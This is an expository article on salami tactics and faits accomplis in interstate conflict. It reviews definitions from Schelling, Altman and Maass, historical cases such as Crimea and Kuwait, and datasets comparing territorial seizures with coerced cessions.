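# Salami tactics and faits accomplis: gaining ground by small unilateral steps

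## Brute force, coercion, fait accompli and salami tactics defined

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one side takes without the other's consent, in the hope that the other will accept the loss rather than escalate. Salami tactics are a series of such gains against the same rival, each too small to provoke major retaliation. Both terms are used mainly in the study of international conflict, where the gain is usually territory, such as an island, a strip of border or a mountain pass. Scholars of the Cold War used them mostly in passing, and political scientists have tried to define them precisely only in about the last decade.

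The political scientist Dan Altman uses a robbery to distinguish brute force, coercion and the fait accompli. A robber who wants a stranger's wallet can shoot him and take it. This is brute force, because the robber overpowers the victim, whose wishes no longer matter. The robber can instead point the gun and demand the wallet. This is coercion, because the victim hands it over himself to avoid being shot. Or the robber can grab the wallet and leave the owner to decide whether to fight for it. This is a fait accompli. It doesn't require killing the owner or getting him to cooperate, but it succeeds only if he lets the robber keep the wallet.

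The use of violence doesn't determine whether a move is a fait accompli. Soldiers carry out most territorial faits accomplis, and they would shoot if they had to. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, describes the violence in Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea as latent, meaning it was present throughout but almost entirely unused. A fait accompli also doesn't have to involve taking land. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, points to Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956, which involved no threat and no gradual approach.

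### Threats that wait and threats that move

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, sorted threats by their purpose. A state uses deterrence to try to stop someone from acting, and compellence, a word Schelling offered for want of a better one, to try to make someone give something up or change course. He complained that "coercion" covers both. The word usually means only compellence in arguments about faits accomplis, as it does in the robbery.

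Deterrence and compellence differ in who has to act. A driver who parks across a lane needs to do nothing more, and the next driver must decide whether to hit him. Making the parked driver move is harder, because the other driver must approach too fast to stop but still leave him time to get out of the way. Compellence therefore needs a deadline. It also needs a stopping point, because "go back" does not specify how far. The side making the demand must also persuade its target that no second demand will follow.

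War would also hurt the state threatening it, so other governments have reason to doubt that the state would carry out its threat. Credibility is the degree to which they believe it anyway. States build credibility through commitments, in which they promise to respond and ensure that breaking the promise would hurt them. A government can sign a treaty and stake its reputation on it, or station a small force, called a tripwire, where any advance would have to overrun it. Schelling thought the American divisions in Cold War Europe worked partly as a tripwire because, although they could not be sure of stopping the Soviet army, their deaths would have brought the United States into the war.

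### Who has to start the fight

Suppose a state claims an island that its neighbor holds, and the neighbor has promised to fight for it. The claimant is the challenger, the side seeking a change at the other's expense, and the neighbor is the defender. The defender can wait, because the challenger would have to start any war. If the challenger then lands troops on an empty beach, deterrence has failed. To get the island back, the defender must drive the troops out or compel them to leave, which means sending ships, setting a deadline and perhaps firing the first shot. A war would do roughly as much harm as it would have the day before the landing, but the defender would now have to start it.

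A fait accompli shifts the burden of escalation to the defender, and most of what is distinctive about it comes from this shift. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, quotes an older statement of the point by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing: "The former defender is now the potential challenger." Jackson quotes another, by the political scientist Oran Young, who called the fait accompli "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate" or else stand down.

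Schelling found the same idea in accident law, where the party with the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision is responsible for it. When both sides dread the collision, he argued, the advantage often goes to the one who arranges the situation to his liking and leaves the other with the last chance to avoid it. He retold a story in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev remarked that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone reminded him that it was not worth a war to him either, Khrushchev agreed, but said that the other side would be the one that had to cross a frontier.

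One limit on this shift is psychological. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, applies prospect theory, in which people accept more risk to escape a loss than to secure a gain. A government that has just lost territory continues for a while to judge its position against the old border. It sees retaking the land as reversing a loss, so it may run risks that it would reject if it judged coolly from the new border. The challenger is betting that the government won't run those risks, and has good reason to make the new arrangement look permanent as fast as it can.

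The defender may also find a response other than war or surrender. In June 1945 French forces under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. They meant to annex it as a "minor frontier adjustment." This was a pure fait accompli, and removing the French by force would have meant attacking an ally. President Truman instead told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more supplies until it left the valley. According to Schelling, this brought results because the French depended absolutely on American supplies, though few defenders have such leverage.

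### Salami tactics

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from party politics. Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communists after the Second World War, boasted of having sliced up the rival Smallholders' Party day by day. He called its right wing fascist until the party pushed those members out, then did the same to the center, until only willing collaborators remained. Rákosi is usually credited with coining the term in the late 1940s, but the historian Norman Stone has suggested that it may have come from Zoltán Pfeiffer, a fierce anti-communist opponent. Coming from Pfeiffer, it would have been an accusation rather than a boast. By April 1952 the term had appeared in a *Time* magazine headline.

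Hungary fits the modern definition of salami tactics rather badly, because the Smallholders expelled their own colleagues under pressure, which makes each step closer to coercion than to a fait accompli. Schelling applied the term to the Cold War and to intrusions on territory and commitments, joking that a child must have invented the method. More than fifty years later, Maass found the term still used loosely and set out to define it by four features: rivalry, faits accomplis, limited scope and possible repetition.

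Rivalry is long-term competition between the same parties in the same arena, in which each counts the other's gains as its own losses. Between rivals, a moved fence that would otherwise be a nuisance matters because of what might follow it.

Each step in salami tactics must be a fait accompli, a change to the status quo that the other side has not agreed to. Maass's examples include broadening a patrol route, building fortifications and occupying territory. This definition excludes some things that people casually call salami tactics. Between the remilitarization of the Rhineland in 1936 and the invasion of Poland in 1939, Hitler made a series of limited demands, each backed by an open or implied ultimatum. Levy treats the Rhineland as a fait accompli and the later demands as coercive diplomacy, the use of threats to win concessions short of war. The demands were gradual and worked for years,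 but they won concessions that the other side agreed to, as Britain and France did at Munich.

A step is limited in scope if the challenger expects it to fall short of provoking major retaliation, so the amount of land taken does not determine whether it qualifies. The same outpost might be a limited step against a distracted defender but not against one with a garrison nearby. The challenger can also be wrong, either by misjudging how much the defender values the target or by goading the defender into a show of resolve. Maass identifies this as the way salami tactics fail.

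Salami tactics also involve repetition. A challenger may plan the whole campaign in advance, or may discover only after one success that another is possible, and Maass counts both. He also insists that salami tactics are a policy, not an outcome, so a challenger whom the defender stops at the first slice was still using them. This is reasonable in theory but awkward in practice, because the label then depends on intentions that a defender can only guess at at the time and that historians may take decades to establish.

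A challenger that wanted one valley, seized it and stopped there carried out only a fait accompli. Maass excludes Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh and China's reabsorption of Hong Kong from salami tactics because they were isolated episodes. (Hong Kong would also be excluded because Britain consented, agreeing by treaty to hand it over.) It is more cautious to use the term "salami tactics" only after a second slice, though the defender has to respond to the first without knowing whether there will be another.

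### Probes and pressure

A challenger takes a slice to keep it, but uses a probe to learn whether the defender will honor a commitment. In Schelling's description, a patrol strays over a border or guards stop a convoy. If the other side resists, the challenger calls the incident an accident or blames a junior officer, avoiding both a fight and the embarrassment of backing down. If nobody objects, the challenger does the same again on a larger scale and treats the earlier occasion as a precedent, so a probe can become a slice without anyone having decided that it should.

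Alexander George and Richard Smoke, in *Deterrence in American foreign policy* (1974), drew a related distinction from eleven case studies of deterrence failure. In Levy's summary, their three patterns differ in the action the challenger takes, and each action goes with a different reading of the commitment:

- If the challenger thinks the commitment weak, it attempts a fait accompli.
- If the commitment looks ambiguous, the challenger may try a limited, reversible probe. It creates a crisis it believes it can control, and so forces the defender to say what it will do. Levy's examples are China's conduct in the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961.
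- If the commitment is unmistakable, the challenger may still apply controlled pressure. It exploits some local advantage and tries to convince the defender that its options are few and its risks too high. The Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 is the standard case.

The Wall looks odd in the middle group because a limited gain that one side takes without consent and keeps for twenty-eight years is a fait accompli by the usual definition. But it also resembles a probe. Schelling wrote that the Western commitment to Berlin as a whole was apparently weak or ambiguous. Once the Wall went up, Western governments had to decide what that commitment obliged them to do, and they interpreted it leniently and left the Wall standing.

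George and Smoke's patterns also differ in pace. A fait accompli defeats deterrence at an identifiable moment. Under a probe or controlled pressure, deterrence fails in stages, giving the defender time to firm up its position and the challenger time to learn from the reaction. George and Smoke found this gradual failure in nearly all of their cases.

### Cases at the edge

American defense planners often speak of a Russian or Chinese "fait accompli" against the Baltic states or Taiwan. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, argues that most of these scenarios are not faits accomplis. The essence of the move, he writes, is "winning without fighting because you expect the other side not to show up." A state facing extinction will fight if it can, because it would lose as much by acquiescing as it could by fighting. Kofman would accept a Russian seizure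 of a town on the Estonian border, or a Chinese landing on an uninhabited island belonging to Taiwan, as a genuine example, but an invasion of Taiwan itself is a war of conquest, however quickly it goes.

Seizing a large territory can still be a fait accompli. Crimea covers about 10,000 square miles and had some two million inhabitants, and both Colas and Kofman count its seizure as a fait accompli, though Kofman calls it an outlier. Ukraine survived the loss and could choose whether to fight over it.

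Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in August 1990 is more complicated because the term "fait accompli" describes a relation between two parties, and the same invasion can be a fait accompli toward one government but not another. Colas lists the seizure among only four cases since 1945 in which one state used its military to absorb another completely. Toward Kuwait it was brute force, since Iraq had driven out the Kuwaiti government and did not need its acquiescence. Toward the United States, which Iraq had not attacked, it was a fait accompli that Washington could either accept or go to war to undo. It failed when an American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army in early 1991.

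Kofman objects, with some justification, that planners apply the phrase "fait accompli against the United States" to almost any scheme for holding off American forces, including bombardment of an ally and limited nuclear strikes. Those are ways of fighting the United States rather than gains it is expected to accept. The label fits Iraq's conquest of Kuwait only to the extent that Iraq expected the Americans to let it stand.

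A blockade resembles a fait accompli because it too leaves the other side to shoot first. Schelling noted that cutting off supplies does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so there is never an obvious moment for a violent response. But the blockading state gets what it wants only if the other side gives in, which makes the blockade a compellent threat already being carried out. The exception is a blockade whose purpose is the closure itself, as when a state simply wants a strait shut, because the state then has its gain from the first day.

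A fait accompli does not require surprise, though people also tend to read that into the definition. Surprise often helps, since a defender with warning can reinforce the target. Jackson divides faits accomplis into decisive and gradual ones, and China's land reclamation in the South China Sea went on in plain view. Other governments could watch each reef grow and still decide, week by week, that stopping the dredgers was not worth a confrontation. Jackson stretches the term further to cover North Korea's small, repeated attacks on the South, but an attack that neither takes nor holds anything is better described as a probe, a word Jackson also uses for it.

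### "Gray zone" and "hybrid warfare"

Much of this behavior is now called "hybrid warfare" or "gray zone" conflict. Hybrid warfare usually refers to a blend of conventional and irregular operations, possibly with militias or other nonstate groups fighting alongside a regular army. Gray zone conflict refers to attempts to change the status quo by unconventional means, in the space between peace and open war. Both categories overlap with salami tactics, and a gray zone campaign often includes small seizures, but it may also consist only of propaganda, trade pressure and cyberattacks that seize nothing. Conversely, a fait accompli can be entirely conventional, as when a uniformed regular battalion openly occupies a disputed hill.

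These newer labels classify conduct by the tools a state uses or by how close it comes to war, while "fait accompli" classifies it by the choice the defender faces afterward. Maass finds the umbrella terms too broad to give precise policy guidance. This seems fair, because a government that learns it is the target of a gray-zone campaign still doesn't know whether it needs troops, better cyber defenses or trade lawyers. Jackson suspects that "gray zone" caught on in policy circles partly because so few people had studied the fait accompli directly.

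## How often states seize territory and how often they extract it by threat

*By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (Altman 2017) counts 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which one state took territory from another by fait accompli, but only 13 publicly declared threats that led a government to hand territory over. Many models of international crises assume that threats drive concessions: one state makes a demand, the other weighs the risk of war, and the less determined side backs down. Altman's figures suggest that states usually gain land from rivals by means other than threats.

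### Counting grabs and cessions

In Altman's data, a land grab is a military deployment that seizes disputed territory with the intention of keeping it. This excludes raids and patrols that cross a border and then return. A cession counts only if the challenger publicly threatened force and the other state then gave up the territory. Altman's example is the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region that Czechoslovakia surrendered to Germany in 1938.

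Land grabs must also be distinguished from brute force, and Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, does so by size. He classifies an attempt to conquer an entire state as brute force and an attempt to conquer a small part of one as a fait accompli. His comparison of the two leaves out overseas colonies. Under this rule, Kuwait in 1990 was a case of brute force and Crimea in 2014 was a fait accompli. The rule is practical because historians can usually establish what a state tried to take, but it is much harder to establish how that state expected the victim to respond. It will sometimes misclassify cases, though. An army that destroys the defending forces in order to take one province has left the defender no choice about whether to fight, yet the attack counts as a fait accompli. Altman offered the classification as a starting point, which seems about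 right.

The more detailed breakdowns come from a March 2017 manuscript of the article published that year. The manuscript's coverage stops in 2015, and it counts 105 land grabs against 12 cessions. The ratio is a little under nine to one in both versions, but it changed over the century. In the manuscript, states made 75 land grabs after 1945 and won only one cession by public threat. That leaves 30 grabs and 11 cessions for the earlier years, when seizure was already more common but threats still produced about a quarter of the gains.

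### How long the gains lasted

A state that seizes a hill on Monday may lose it on Friday, so the manuscript also records what became of each gain.

| | Land grabs | Cessions under public threat |
|---|---|---|
| All gains, 1918–2015 | 105 | 12 |
| Challenger still held the territory when the dispute ended | 52 | 12 |
| Challenger held it without interruption for ten years | 42 | 4 |

Every state that won territory by threat still held it when the dispute ended, as one might expect when the loser has agreed to the transfer. States that seized land still held it in roughly half of cases. Only a third of the cessions lasted ten years (last row), probably because nine of the twelve came between 1937 and 1940, and the Second World War soon overturned much of what Germany and its partners had gained. Even so, seizures that lasted a decade outnumber cessions that lasted a decade by more than ten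 to one.

Of the 105 land grabs, 77 were opening moves. The other 28 were retaliatory, with the victim of an opening move immediately seizing some territory in return. Of the 77 opening moves, 28 led to war, and these may include some of the cases in which the victim retaliated with a land grab. A war rate of more than one in three is high for a move meant to gain something without a war.

Seizing islands has carried very little risk, even though there has been an average of one war for every three territorial seizures overall. By Altman's 2018 count, states had seized islands 36 times since 1918, and only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands had led to war. Over that period, no third party had fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure.

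### The threats that failed

Altman's data cover only territorial gains, including seizures that the victim reversed within days. Seizures still outnumber gains made by threat when only lasting gains are counted. But because the data omit threats that failed, they can't show how often threats succeed.

Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, built a dataset of compellent threats that includes the ones that failed. Compellence had received much less attention than deterrence. His search of political science journals from 1960 to 2006 found 152 security studies articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent." *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) defines a compellent threat as an explicit demand, backed by a threat of military force, that another state change the status quo in some material way.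 The challenger can convey the threat in words or through public military maneuvers that coincide with the demand. The dataset excludes threats between states already at war with each other, threats against rebel groups, and warnings against actions not yet taken, which are deterrence.

He found 210 episodes, and in 87 of them, or 41 percent, the target complied in full. Territorial demands appeared in 123, or about three every two years, compared with slightly more than one land grab a year in Altman's data. States therefore tried to gain territory by threat at least as often as they successfully seized it, but they gained far less land that way. The scarcity of cessions can't be explained by a lack of threats.

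Dividing Altman's 13 cessions by Sechser's 123 territorial threats gives about 11 percent, which is not a reliable success rate because the two studies count different things. Sechser counts a demand that troops leave a disputed area as territorial, so his list includes defenders trying to undo a seizure as well as challengers trying to obtain new land. A defender who wins such a demand gets back what was seized, which is not a cession in Altman's sense. The 41 percent success rate is not a measure of territorial threats alone, because it covers every kind of issue, including import tariffs and weapons inspections.

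The success rate of threats also depends on how success is defined. *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, a later book by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, re-examines the same 210 threats and counts one as a success only if the target complied without the challenger having to use force. By that definition, nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent, as reported in Perkovich (2017), *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. The failures include Britain's demand in 1982 that Argentina leave the Falklands and the American demand in 1990 that Iraq leave Kuwait. Britain and the United States were trying to reverse seizures of territory by threat, and both had to fight.

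So threats of all kinds succeed between 30 and 40 percent of the time, depending on how strictly success is defined, and challengers still held about half of their land grabs when the dispute ended. By success rate, the two methods are much closer than nine to one. This comparison is still loose, because governments choose when to use each method. A state may seize territory only where it is undefended and make threats only where it is defended, in which case neither rate can be used to judge how the other method would have done in the same dispute.

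One of Sechser's comparisons does agree with Altman's. Targets complied in full in 81 of the 162 episodes in which the challenger backed its demand with mobilization or conspicuous maneuvers, but in only 6 of the 48 in which it relied on the threat alone. Military moves therefore accompanied the demand in 81 of the 87 cases of full compliance.

### Other objections to the ratio

Retaliatory land grabs inflate the total, since one border dispute can enter the data twice. Removing all 28 from the manuscript's count leaves 77 land grabs against 12 cessions, still more than six to one. There is a case for keeping them, because a state that has just lost territory also chooses between issuing an ultimatum and seizing land, and in these 28 cases it seized land.

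A harder objection is that Altman and Sechser would both miss threats that nobody voiced, since Altman requires a public threat and Sechser an explicit demand. A small country may sign away a province because it knows what its neighbor's army could do, and the treaty will look like ordinary diplomacy. Sechser does include some threats delivered privately, such as Robert Kennedy's to the Soviet ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis. But a news source of the time documents more than 90 percent of his cases, which could mean that secret threats are rare or merely that researchers are more likely to find threats that newspapers reported.

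Sechser replies that a compellent threat is difficult to hint at. A state doesn't have to say "do not invade" to be understood, but if it wants a particular valley, it has to tell the target which one. This is persuasive for a sudden demand, but less so for a claim that a neighbor has been repeating for fifty years, because the target already knows what the stronger side wants.

Sechser and Fuhrmann provide some indirect evidence from 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, including those in which no one made an explicit threat. According to Perkovich, nuclear-armed states won territorial concessions at a rate of 35 percent and other states at 36 percent. If unspoken fear produced most of these concessions, the most frightening states should have won more of them. The test is imperfect, since nuclear weapons are poorly suited to gaining a strip of border and an ordinary army next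 door may frighten people more. But the figures do show that states obtain territory by negotiation fairly often. Altman's ratio compares seizure with open threats, not with diplomacy in general.

The cessions cluster in 1937–1940. Outside those four years, the manuscript has only three in nearly a century, so the cluster makes coercion look more effective than it usually was. But it also shows that threats can win territory in the right conditions. Sechser's data peak at about the same time, in 1935–1939, when Germany and Japan were expanding and the Soviet Union was making demands on Finland and the Baltic states. The targets faced neighbors that seemed able and willing to take everything. Such neighbors were mostly absent during the century used to calculate the ratio, so it might not hold if they became common again.

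Finally, territory may be easier to seize than other things states demand, because soldiers can occupy it. Of Sechser's 210 episodes, 99 involved demands for a change of policy, 23 for a change of leadership and 15 for reparations. Most of these goals require the other government's cooperation or its removal. But territory is also the most frequent subject of Sechser's threats, so Altman's finding covers the largest single class of military disputes.

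Sechser classifies the Soviet missile deployment in Cuba as a fait accompli because the Soviets demanded nothing and hoped to finish the launch sites before the United States discovered them. An earlier dataset by the political scientist Walter Petersen listed the deployment as a compellent threat. Altman's count covers only territorial faits accomplis, so it doesn't estimate how often states use other kinds.

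### From large conquests to small seizures

According to *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020), states attempting conquest before 1945 often began a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small region first and then tried to avoid war. Attempts to conquer entire states became rare, but attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized.

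Challengers also increasingly targeted places with few inhabitants and no military garrison. Both features lower the chance of war, because there are fewer people to rescue and no soldiers have to die in the landing. The 2020 article still treats each seizure as a gamble, because an empty place can matter a great deal to the government that claims it.

Altman had also found in his doctoral dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), that about two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted geographical gray areas. He describes a crisis as a competition in which the challenger looks for gains it can make unilaterally and the defender sets red lines to prevent them. A gray area is a weakness in one of those lines that lets a challenger advance without clearly crossing it.

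That figure covers only the places that states seized. To know whether gray areas attract seizures, one would also need to know how much of the disputed territory that nobody seized was equally gray. If two-thirds of all disputed land is gray, challengers may not be seeking out gray areas at all. The dissertation also relies on detailed case studies of the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis, which, unlike a percentage, can show statesmen looking for gaps.

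The data now run to 2024. Altman's book *Taking Territory* (Cornell University Press, 2026) draws on 175 conquest attempts since 1918. The figure of 112 counted territory that states actually took by fait accompli, so the 175 does not update it. *Dan Altman: Taking Territory*, a notice from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center (2026), where Altman was once a postdoctoral fellow, gives the main results as that the fait accompli has become the predominant form of conquest and that miscalculated ones set off many of the wars since 1945. The second result fits the manuscript's war rate.

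### Why anyone wants such small places

Many of the places that states seize are worth very little. If the average target has few people and little economic value, the usual explanations for conquest, such as resources or the wish to recover fellow nationals, can't explain much. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that these explanations largely fail for the period since 1945. They write that states more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it." They attribute many of the attempts to career incentives within the armed forces, since an officer who takes a disputed hill may win a promotion or political office.

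*Taking Territory* gives a similar list of motives: image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. A Vanderbilt University study, *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, focuses on governments that fear being overthrown. It found statistically that rising domestic turbulence leads to land grabs, and it examines cases including the Falklands and the 1963 Sand War between Morocco and Algeria. According to the study, many land grabs end peacefully, but governments that face a high risk of overthrow and have poor information about the other side make seizures that are more likely to escalate.

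These motives affect how to read the durability table. A general who seizes an outpost, gets into the newspapers and withdraws under pressure a month later has failed by Altman's measure, because he didn't keep the land. If he wanted publicity, he may have succeeded. Some of the 53 land grabs that challengers did not hold to the end of the dispute may have been successes for this reason. These motives also mean that a defender cannot judge how attractive a place is to a challenger from what the place itself is worth.

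### The argument over the territorial integrity norm

For about two decades, many scholars attributed the decline of conquest to the territorial integrity norm, which the political scientist Mark Zacher defined as the rule that states should not use force to change the boundaries between them. His figures, which Goettlich (2025) reproduces in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, seem at first to support this explanation. Territory changed hands in about 80 percent of territorial wars between 1648 and 1917, and in 16 of 18 from 1918 to 1945. States fought another 40 territorial wars from 1946 to 2000, but territory changed hands in only 12 of them.

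Altman objects that this evidence comes largely from lists of wars, which miss the faits accomplis that worked. His data, which include small seizures, show that conquest of whole states declined sharply but seizures of small, thinly populated and ungarrisoned territories did not. He argues that if states had come to regard changing borders by force as illegitimate, the small seizures should have declined too. He concludes that the constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war, and that conquest declined because war did rather than the other way around.

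This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the norm, but weaker evidence against a version that depends on how much territory is taken. Governments may find the conquest of a country intolerable but only regret the loss of someone else's reef, and a challenger who knows this will seize the reef. Fear of war would produce the same behavior, and the two explanations are hard to separate in a dataset, since invasions are likely to cause wars partly because other governments find them so outrageous. The best test would be to look at opportunities for large seizures that carried little risk of war. If challengers passed those up too, the norm would explain some of their restraint, but there can't have been many such opportunities.

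Goettlich disputes the belief that no effective limits on conquest existed before the First World War. European states took no territory from one another's established colonies between 1815 and 1914, although the political scientist Kalevi Holsti counts 18 wars among them in that period. He counts 29 in the previous century, 4 of them over colonial competition. Goettlich attributes the change to legal and moral rules that Europeans applied to each other while brutally conquering other peoples.

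Goettlich expects governments to change how they apply the norm against conquest before it disappears altogether. On his reading, international law already protects a state's territory against every kind of intervention, with no exception for small seizures, but Altman's data suggest that governments have made that exception in practice since 1945. Much of the current alarm assumes instead that the norm will either survive or collapse. Russia is fighting to annex parts of Ukraine, and President Trump has threatened to take over Canada, Greenland, Gaza and the Panama Canal. Tanisha Fazal, who studies the conquest of states, warned in 2022 that the norm could become another casualty of the war in Ukraine.

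## Why a state would seize something rather than demand it

States have gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by public threat, even though a successful threat requires less of the challenger. The challenger gets a treaty signed by the loser without landing troops or fighting a battle. Altman offers four explanations, all of which assume that both governments calculate rationally and would rather avoid war. Several can apply to the same dispute, but they rest on different premises.

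### Threats that fail to convince

A challenger knows how much it would risk for a piece of land, while the defender can only guess. Political scientists call this willingness to fight "resolve." A challenger with little resolve gains by pretending to have more, so the defender waits for a signal that a bluffer wouldn't send. Altman suggests that no signal may be convincing enough. Mobilizing an army is expensive, for example, but a government can do it and still stop short of war. A challenger that takes the land doesn't have to convince anyone first. Altman notes in slides published by the research firm NSI (2018) that credibility helps the challenger afterward, because it still has to keep what it took.

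If this is right, even sincere threats should often fail. In *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交*, Onishi (2023) found ten threats meant to undo faits accomplis between 1946 and 2001 in Sechser's dataset. Only one worked, the American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States had to make concessions too. Over the same years, a third of all threats in the dataset succeeded. In all nine failures the threatening state went on to use force, but in five of them the target had expected it not to. President Nasser, for example, thought the ultimatum Britain and France sent Egypt in 1956 was a bluff, and was astonished when they attacked.

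These targets were unusually hard to convince, however. A government that has just seized something, unlike a defender on its own land, probably acted because it expected little resistance, and Onishi finds that such expectations rarely change once formed. Some of the targets also refused because they thought they could hold their own in a fight, a reason unrelated to signals.

Some signals do persuade, however. In Sechser's data, half the targets complied when military moves backed the demand. Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013) shows with a formal model that even a threat that a state loses nothing by making can convey resolve. A higher demand makes the state look more willing to fight, provided that both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict and that a credible high demand doesn't guarantee a good result. Threats may also fail because challengers ask for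 too much. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* argues that military power emboldens states to make larger and riskier demands, so strong states may be no more likely than weak ones to win without a fight.

### What a demand gives away

A demand reveals what the challenger wants and gives the defender time to prepare, a drawback that The National Interest's *South China Sea* also emphasizes. Altman's argument from surprise applies only if the place is weakly held, the defender could reinforce it before the challenger acts, and reinforcements would make a difference. In 1939 the Soviet Union spent months pressing Finland for islands, a naval base and a new border near Leningrad. According to Sechser, Soviet negotiators kept pointing to islands on a map and asking whether the Finns might give them up. Finland refused, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet troops died in the invasion that followed.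 A challenger that wanted only the islands might have done better to seize them without asking.

Surprise can't explain every seizure, because many disputed places stay empty for decades while a neighbor publicly claims them. A defender that hasn't garrisoned an island after thirty years of speeches may not do so after one more demand. The surprise explanation would be weaker if challengers seized such places as often when the defender couldn't reinforce them as when it could do so within a week.

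A threat may also look like weakness. The defender can reason that a challenger willing to risk a seizure would already have carried it out, so a challenger that is still making threats probably isn't willing. The defender therefore refuses, which gives determined challengers another reason to skip the threat. This reasoning holds only if defenders expect determined states to seize without threatening first. It can explain why states keep doing so once that is the usual practice, but something else, perhaps the advantage of surprise, must explain how the practice began.

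The argument also assumes that the challenger could have seized what it is demanding. A government can't seize a change in its neighbor's tariffs, so the neighbor can infer little about its resolve from its choice to demand one. If the argument is right, threats over land that the challenger could easily have occupied should fail more often than similarly serious threats over things it couldn't seize.

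### Why the defender should wait

Suppose a challenger demands an uninhabited island and threatens to occupy it if the defender refuses. The defender is certain to lose the island if it complies, but if it refuses, it might keep the island because the challenger might not carry out the threat. Even if the challenger does, the defender is little worse off than if it had complied, so it should refuse.

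This is perhaps the most convincing of Altman's four explanations, because it also explains the exceptions. It holds only when the challenger threatens to take no more than it is demanding, and when the defender can decide not to fight once the troops arrive. Under a threat of general war, a defender that refuses a demand risks losing much more. Czechoslovakia would have risked far more than the Sudetenland by refusing to give it up in 1938, and most of the cessions that Altman counted date from the same few years. Finland is harder to explain, because it refused Stalin's demands even though he could have taken much more, and it ended up ceding more territory than he had originally demanded.

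The explanation would be doubtful if defenders regularly gave up small, empty places to challengers that threatened only to occupy them. Altman finds just one case since 1945 of a state ceding territory to a public threat, which suggests such concessions are rare, although defenders might make some quietly.

### Humiliation and consent

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on the defender's estimate of the challenger's resolve, is that having territory seized may humiliate a leader less than handing it over. Opponents can attack a president for years for signing away a province, but a president can at least protest if another state seizes it. If voters or generals judge leaders this way, a government may refuse to concede territory whose seizure it would tolerate.

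It isn't clear that ceding land under threat hurts a leader politically more than tolerating its seizure. Voters can also punish a government for failing to guard what it had, and Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary within days of the Argentine landing in the Falklands. Testing the claim would require comparing how often leaders lost office after ceding land under threat and after tolerating a seizure of similar value.

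A government may also seize land for domestic political reasons. In the formal model behind *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a government may grab land it considers worthless to satisfy an opposition that wants it, provided that the seizure isn't too costly. A demand that the neighbor publicly refused would do little to satisfy that opposition.

The other explanation is that a state gives up its legal claim to land when it signs a treaty of cession, but can still press that claim later if it loses the land without consenting. In 1965, Pakistan occupied Kanjarkot, in the disputed salt marsh of the Rann of Kutch, and India's threats failed to get it back. Britain mediated a ceasefire that sent the dispute to arbitration, so India at least got a hearing, though the arbitrators awarded Kanjarkot to Pakistan.

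This explains why defenders refuse to sign, but not why challengers prefer to seize, since a challenger would presumably want legal title too. The law has also changed. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty that a state obtains by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. A coerced signature is therefore worth less to the challenger than it once was, which may help explain why forced cessions nearly disappeared after 1945. But the defender also loses less by signing, and so should be more willing to sign.

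### Tarar's model

Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) observed that in most formal models of a crisis, one state makes an offer and the other can only accept it or go to war. In 2016 Ahmer Tarar published a model that adds the option of seizure. *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey 2020) describes this model. A satisfied state and a dissatisfied state dispute something divisible, such as land, and the balance of military power between them is fixed. The dissatisfied state can open negotiations or seize part of the land. If it seizes, the other state must either accept the new division or fight to reverse it.

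Tarar traces the decision to seize to a commitment problem, in which two parties can't reach an agreement they would both like because one can't be trusted to keep it. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the challenger in the model doesn't trust the defender not to make military preparations that would block a seizure or make it harder. The challenger would therefore lose its opportunity by negotiating.

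In a made-up example, a defender holds a valley of 100 square miles, each worth one point to either side. The winner of a war would get the whole valley, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. The challenger has a 20 percent chance of winning if the defender has had time to reinforce, and 40 percent if the challenger lands by surprise and digs in. The challenger also loses 2 points by landing.

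| | Defender reinforced after a demand | Defender surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's chance of winning a war | 20% | 40% |
| Value of war to the challenger | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 10 − 2 = 28 |
| Value of war to the defender | 80 − 10 = 70 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Transfers that both prefer to war | 10 to 30 square miles | 28 to 50 square miles |

If the challenger lands by surprise and takes 40 square miles, the defender still has 60. War is worth only 50 to the defender, so it lets the land go, and the challenger ends up with 38 points after subtracting 2 for the landing. If the challenger demands the land first, the defender reinforces and will then give up no more than 30. The challenger therefore does better by seizing land than it could by demanding it.

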